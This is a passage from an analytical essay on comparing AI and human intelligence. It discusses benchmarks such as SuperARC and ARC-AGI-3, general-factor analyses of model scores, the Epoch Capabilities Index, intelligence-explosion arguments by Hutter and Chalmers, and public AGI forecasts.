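| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and that newer versions often do worse than older ones. But the scoring produces some odd rankings. ChatGPT-4.5 comes first among the language models even though it found no real patterns and Claude 3.5 found six. Mistral, which only copied, beats Llama 4 Scout, which found one real pattern. The three newest models in the table could presumably have copied out a short string, which would have raised their scores. They may have scored zero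 because they looked for real patterns and failed, or because they had trouble with the instructions, and the score would be the same in either case.

The researchers' own method got the top score of 1.000, and they say it excels "by design". It runs a huge number of tiny programs, records what they print, and combines the results to find short descriptions of longer strings. The researchers also use this method to judge how compact the formulas are. They treat it as an example of artificial superintelligence in the sense their test measures, although it can't hold a conversation or plan a journey. They acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense and social intelligence.

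The published ranking contains no human result, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well at such tasks. If people scored close to zero, as ChatGPT-5.2 did, the test would place them far below a pattern-finding program. That would fit the claim that machines can rank above humans, but few people would find it worrying.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a better comparison between people and current AI systems, although it isn't a universal measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, created the test, and it reflects his view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. It consists of small, game-like interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to explore each one to find out how it works and what the goal is.

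People can solve all of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16 per cent for that newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

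The difference comes from the software around the model. A language model can't play a game alone, so another program, called a harness, has to pass it the game's display and send its moves back to the game. The harness also affects what the model remembers. The record of a long game can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and some of it must then be shortened or dropped. A model that loses its notes on how a door works may have to work it out again.

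The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage this record. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The Next Web was blunter and titled its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

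In Legg and Hutter's terms, though, both figures are correct, because their score measures behaviour and the same model with two harnesses counts as two agents. Comparing different companies' models requires keeping the harness the same, but a test of whether a machine can do what people do can reasonably let it use a good memory, since people use theirs. This would be unfair only if the designers had tailored the memory features to these games, because they would then have solved part of the problem themselves.

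Machine scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months, so a ranking of people and machines can quickly become out of date. But the test can't show that a machine is above people in general, because it contains only environments that people can solve. That excludes the tasks at which machines might have the greatest advantage, and a perfect score would only show that a machine had matched people. The 2011 study had roughly the opposite bias if its random patterns suited algorithms, as Legg and Veness suspect. Neither test establishes how much weight each type of environment should have in an overall comparison.

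### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look very different. Researchers often summarise this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If that total captures a large share of the differences, psychologists treat it as a measure of the general factor, or g.

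The size of the share depends mainly on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.4, the general factor, g, accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only 10 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent. Different sets of tests produce almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts success in education and work.

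The correlations between tests are good evidence that one number can give useful information about people. Researchers disagree about what causes the general factor, g. Some think it reflects a single capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities and that any two tests share some of them. A third explanation is that abilities help one another develop, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. All of these would produce similar correlations, so a strong general factor doesn't prove that people have more or less of a single capacity.

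### Do AI scores rise together?

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same method to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores are missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five main benchmarks, one component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

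The 90 per cent figure is far higher than in people, but much of it comes from mixing old and new models. If someone tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly, though they are barely related among ten-year-olds. Similarly, later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removes the trend over time, the share falls to 77 per cent. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found about 66 per cent across 591 models.

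The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to changes between periods. The table gives the first component's share in each period, with the number of models in brackets.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4) | – |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained bigger models on more data, so the models' abilities all improved together. Later the companies specialised. For example, they trained some models to reason at length before answering and gave others extra training in programming.

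The largest fall, from 92 to 64 per cent, depends on only four models in the last period, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a statistical test. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent is better supported. In both periods, a single component is stronger than chance would produce, but each period has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. When Krakauer adds models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the share stays above 90 per cent on the four benchmarks.

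The fall may also have occurred because the best models were getting close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. If four models score 92, 93, 93 and 94 on a test, small chance differences decide their order, and the results will correlate poorly with anything else. Krakauer recognises that a benchmark becomes useless for this analysis once models reach its ceiling, but he still attributes the fall to specialisation. Specialisation and the ceiling may both have contributed.

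Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because most of the correlations that remain after he removes the first component are negative. But most of them would be negative even without any trade-off. The first component is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks. Removing it leaves the differences between a model's scores and its own average, which must add up to about zero. A model that has improved at everything will still be below its own average on something. For this reason alone, the remaining correlations among five benchmarks should average about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

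Among the remaining correlations, competition mathematics is still linked to graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic to programming (0.53). Two models with the same overall level can therefore have different strengths, which a single number does not show.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI rates models with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability level for each model. A model should do well on benchmarks far below its level and badly on those far above it. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. This is useful because a 2023 model would have completely failed a benchmark hard enough for a 2026 model.

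Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra together show the highest score rising steadily, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The units are arbitrary and unrelated to the human average, so these scores are not IQs, although they look like them.

The index is compatible with Krakauer's finding that models are becoming less alike, because Epoch compares models from different years. When Krakauer does the same, one component accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation. General progress over three years is much larger than the differences in strengths between models from the same few months. One number therefore summarises progress well but is a poorer guide to choosing between two new models. Epoch's method also assumes a single dimension, so getting one number for each model isn't evidence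 that models have one underlying ability.

### Why two factors don't make one scale

A general factor exists among people, and something like it exists among AI models. This doesn't mean that both factors measure the same thing or that we can simply combine the two scales, as the following invented scores show.

| | Arithmetic | Conversation | Equal weights | Arithmetic counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
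| Person A | 40 | 50 | 90 | 170 |
| Person B | 50 | 60 | 110 | 210 |
| Person C | 60 | 70 | 130 | 250 |
| Machine A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 220 |
| Machine B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 260 |
| Machine C | 90 | 30 | 120 | 300 |

Among the people, those who are better at arithmetic are also better at conversation, so one factor explains all the differences between them. The same is true of the machines. But Person C ranks above every machine when the two skills are weighted equally, while Machines B and C rank above every person when arithmetic counts three times as much as conversation.

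Any positive weights rank the three people in the same order, and the same is true of the three machines, so we can't use either group's results to choose the weights. The choice affects only how people rank against machines. Across all six, the correlation between arithmetic and conversation is −0.63. Someone who saw only the combined results might think that being good at one made an agent worse at the other, but within each group, the agents that are better at one are also better at the other.

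A factor describes how the members of one population differ from each other. Applying it to a second population requires showing that test scores relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it even when comparing people from different countries. The program that solved 28 number series fails this check badly, because that score would suggest good results on many other tests for a person but not for the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues likewise concluded from their own experiment that a test may work for people and for machines separately but still not place them on one scale.

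The units also depend on the population, as they do for IQ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that it isn't clear which machines to average over. Krakauer scores his 19 models from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. If he added a stronger model, all the scores in between would change.

The weights would stop mattering if a machine were better than people at everything on the list. Until then, separate scores are more informative than a total. In the OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo proposes describing AI systems by 14 abilities that may vary independently. Such a profile could show, for instance, that a system was ahead of most people in ten abilities and behind in four.

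## What the argument can and cannot support in a forecast

A forecast about machines and people has to name an event that somebody could later check. "A program will have a higher Legg–Hutter score than any human" doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can calculate the score. Forecasters who draw on the theory therefore need another basis for their thresholds, and in practice they use tasks that people do.

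### How the 2026 DeepMind report uses the score

Genewein and colleagues take from the score a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. Using a continuum means they do not have to specify exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. They describe their use of the score as "not literal" and say it helps them think about what happens as the set of relevant tasks keeps growing.

Their working definitions rely on human tasks instead. They measure AGI against the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) against large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't count as ASI because they are superhuman only at playing Go and predicting protein shapes, respectively.

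A system could therefore move up the continuum without coming closer to being an ASI. Learning medicine and law, however, would bring it much closer while hardly changing its score.

The report's numerical forecasts are about computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3. They multiply these to get 11.25 and round down to 10. At that rate, "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. They warn that each estimate is uncertain.

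The computing trend doesn't determine how much more capable AI would become, and Genewein and colleagues leave that question open. Suppose effective compute grows ten-billion-fold over the decade. A capability that gains one point for every tenfold increase would gain ten points, while one that grows in proportion to effective compute would become ten billion times greater.

### Reasons to doubt a plateau at the human level

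Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers groups of AI systems. They cite current theory in support, but the theory shows only that the scale extends above human intelligence. The reasons to expect machines to reach those higher levels come from facts about computers.

Speed is one advantage AI systems have over humans. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware can make its internal processing faster. Memory is another advantage, since current models can memorise large parts of the internet. Copying may matter even more. A country that needs a thousand more surgeons has to train each of them for years, whereas the owner of one trained AI system can copy it a thousand times, including everything it has learned. The copies can then share their experience and, if they are similar enough, pool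 the adjustments that training makes to them. All these advantages grow as computers improve, and human brains can't improve in the same way.

The Legg–Hutter score would reflect these advantages unevenly. A better memory would raise it, but speed would help only indirectly, because the score counts rounds, not hours. A million copies doing separate jobs might score no higher than one copy, although they would do a million times as much work.

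Genewein and colleagues argue that billions of fast, human-level systems would together amount to a step from AGI to ASI, even if none of them was more intelligent than a person. This is plausible for work that can be divided up, but less clear for problems that need one very good idea. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) saw no clear positive correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. Genewein and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether groups of nearly identical models gain much from working together. Fast systems also can't speed up some kinds of work, such as a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

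### What would be growing

Hutter's 2012 paper is about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, until machines far exceed human intelligence. He asks what exactly would be growing and whether it could grow forever.

He imagines a simulated world inhabited by intelligent programs. If faster computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see events in the simulation speed up until they can no longer follow them. Speed has exploded, but nobody in the simulation makes better decisions. Using the extra computing power to add inhabitants wouldn't make any individual more intelligent either, although a larger society might produce inventions faster.

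If the inhabitants speed up and their surroundings don't, however, they have longer to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, because thinking can extract only so much from limited information. Someone who had a year to consider each toss of a fair coin would still guess right only half the time. So even if Genewein and colleagues' computing forecast is correct, the effect on intelligence depends on how people use the computing.

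Hutter then considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses it does, because a perfect strategy cannot be improved. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though finding it by searching every possible game is infeasible. On the Legg–Hutter scale, AIXI is the limit. At face value, Hutter says, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how far below it people are, which nobody knows. Hutter doubts that people are already almost as good as possible at achieving their goals, though he says he can't rule it out. He reasons that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop near us. This is sensible, but it comes from comparing animals, not from the formula. The proof that some program outscores every human doesn't show how large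 the gap is, since it works for a gap of any size.

### Units, costs and dates

Even if we knew the size of the gap, we wouldn't know what it was worth. Hutter illustrates this with a chess program whose playing strength, I, rises steadily towards the perfect value of 1. Nothing explodes. But someone could measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), which keeps every ranking the same:

| Strength on the original scale | Strength on the new scale |
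|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

On the new scale, a program's strength goes to infinity as it approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, since a program at 0.999 is hardly better than one at 0.998. But he also thinks that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which one survives or gains power. Equal steps on the Legg–Hutter scale therefore needn't mean equal steps in power, and a forecaster who expected a machine to lead people by 0.01 couldn't tell from that number whether the lead would matter.

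The score also leaves out the resources each step uses. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. For example, if a planner examines every possible future in a world with two actions and four percepts, each extra step it looks ahead multiplies its work by eight. Their estimate gives a ten-billion-fold growth in computing over a decade, which would let this planner look only 11 steps further ahead.

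Practical systems don't rely on brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues point out that it fails even in chess, and that progress comes mostly from searching more cleverly, for instance by learning to recognise promising positions. The compute that brute force requires is therefore a poor guide to how much the systems companies build will need, and the theory doesn't provide a better estimate. Without knowing how much compute each step takes, we can't use the theory to forecast a date.

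### Chalmers: an explosion without a measure of intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers develops a version of the argument that doesn't need a general scale of intelligence. He first assumes that such a scale exists and uses it to define three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

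He argues that people will eventually create AI, for example by simulating a brain or by repeating in software what evolution did. AI+ should follow because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works. He notes that having children, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, can't easily be improved in this way. AI++ should follow because a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine than they could, which could then design a better one still, and so on.

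The last step requires more than each machine being more intelligent than its designer. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the improvement starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, no machine is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, even though each is still more intelligent than its designer. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

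Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can greatly affect what someone designs. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. One example is weak support for a general rule, especially since the computer also depended on many other people's work. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders of the hypothesis rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

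Chalmers also recognises that percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If his argument works with one measure, it will almost certainly fail with some other measure that ranks everyone in the same order, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean.

He then restates the argument without intelligence. It needs only two capacities, G and H. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. H must be something people care about that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, both capacities will explode unless something intervenes. G can also raise H indirectly. Good designers may be no happier than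 anyone else, but they might be better at creating happy systems.

Chalmers's version doesn't need a list of all environments, weights for them or a reference machine. It needs abilities to go together only in one type of system that people can build, not in every possible agent. Like Legg and Hutter, he judges systems by their behaviour, but he adds three assumptions that their definition doesn't contain: that G amplifies itself, that H increases with G, and that there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build such machines. He thinks the most likely defeaters involve motivation, because people or the machines themselves may not want to continue.

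Hutter keeps the Legg–Hutter score, but he assumes that everything in nature is computable and that there is a society of competing agents with ever more computing power. He argues that competition would push these agents towards AIXI. He relies on competition for much of what Chalmers gets from proportional improvement.

The Legg–Hutter score would be a bad choice for Chalmers's G because it cannot exceed 1. A system that scored 0.6 and improved by 10 per cent each generation would have to pass 1 after six generations. Chalmers allows growth to stop after a limited number of generations, but he suggests that superintelligence might require 100 times human intelligence. No machine could achieve that on the Legg–Hutter scale unless people scored below 0.01.

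Evidence about specific capacities is easier to get. Researchers can study whether AI systems that program well are also good at science, and Krakauer's comparison of benchmarks is a small start. Genewein and colleagues say that weak forms of self-improvement are already happening, with AI helping to write research code and design chips. They don't know whether this will accelerate or fade, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

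Chalmers's argument doesn't produce dates. He stipulates only that AI will come "within centuries" and each later step "within decades". He calls both limits conservative and thinks the later steps might take only years. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years. He based this on the field's history, in which the hard part had been finding the right software.

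### Judging machines on one kind of problem

Dominitz and Manski use decision theory, instead of a universal measure, to ask whether machines are better than people at a particular hard problem, missing data. In their framework, a decision maker has a set of options, an aim and a list of the ways the world might be. They define intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic list, one that doesn't exclude real possibilities or ignore credible information, though they admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague. They don't count the ability to calculate the best option as intelligence, just as nobody calls an abacus intelligent for being faster than a person.

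Election polls have the same problem as the income survey, but with far more people missing. In one American poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of those who responded supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. With no assumptions about the others, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Dominitz and Manski suggest narrowing such a range by limiting how much respondents and non-respondents can differ, though the limit is difficult to justify. A limit of 5 percentage points, for example, would give a range of about 49.5 to 59.3 per cent.

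Dominitz and Manski conclude that AI systems based on current machine learning won't be better than people at finding credible assumptions like this. They don't rule out that a new kind of AI will be, and they would accept that as evidence of superintelligence. They base their conclusion on a review of published machine-learning methods, which mostly fill gaps by assuming that missing data resemble the rest. Their criticism of those methods is fair, but they didn't test an AI system and a group of statisticians on the same poll. A general-purpose language model that had learned from Manski's papers might well suggest a range.

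Such a contest would be easy to set up. Machines and statisticians could each give ranges for several polls, and follow-up surveys of the people who hadn't responded could show whose ranges were narrow and still contained the true value. The result would be clear without a universal scale, but it would apply only to this kind of problem.

### What forecasting questions ask

Public forecasts of AGI similarly use a list of tasks or jobs as the threshold. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Developers can't just combine a specialised program for each task. The question resolves when someone demonstrates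 such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. In August 2025, the median forecast was July 2032.

Most people couldn't meet these criteria, since they can't program at that level or answer specialist questions in dozens of fields. In other respects the threshold may be too low. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific insights. A system could also be capable of those jobs and still fail the model car task, because robotics lags behind.

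The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, uses a much more demanding threshold. AGI has to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

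The forecasts of 2032 and 2050 thus differ partly because they are for different events. They may also differ because of who made them, as 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a median estimate of only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. But that was before ChatGPT led many people to expect AGI sooner.

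Neither question depends on the Legg–Hutter score, so choosing another reference machine would change the score of every person and program without changing how either question resolves. The proof that some program outscores every human should move these forecasts very little, because it doesn't concern programs that anyone could build. At most, it refutes the view that the probability is zero because surpassing human ability is logically impossible.

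ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it would be harder to turn into a forecasting question, because nobody is going to have tens of thousands of experts work for a decade with 2010 technology as a comparison. A question would have to use substitutes, such as problems that whole research fields had failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention a possible example, a proof by OpenAI's AI systems about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Even if the proof is correct, it covers only one of the many tasks in their definition.
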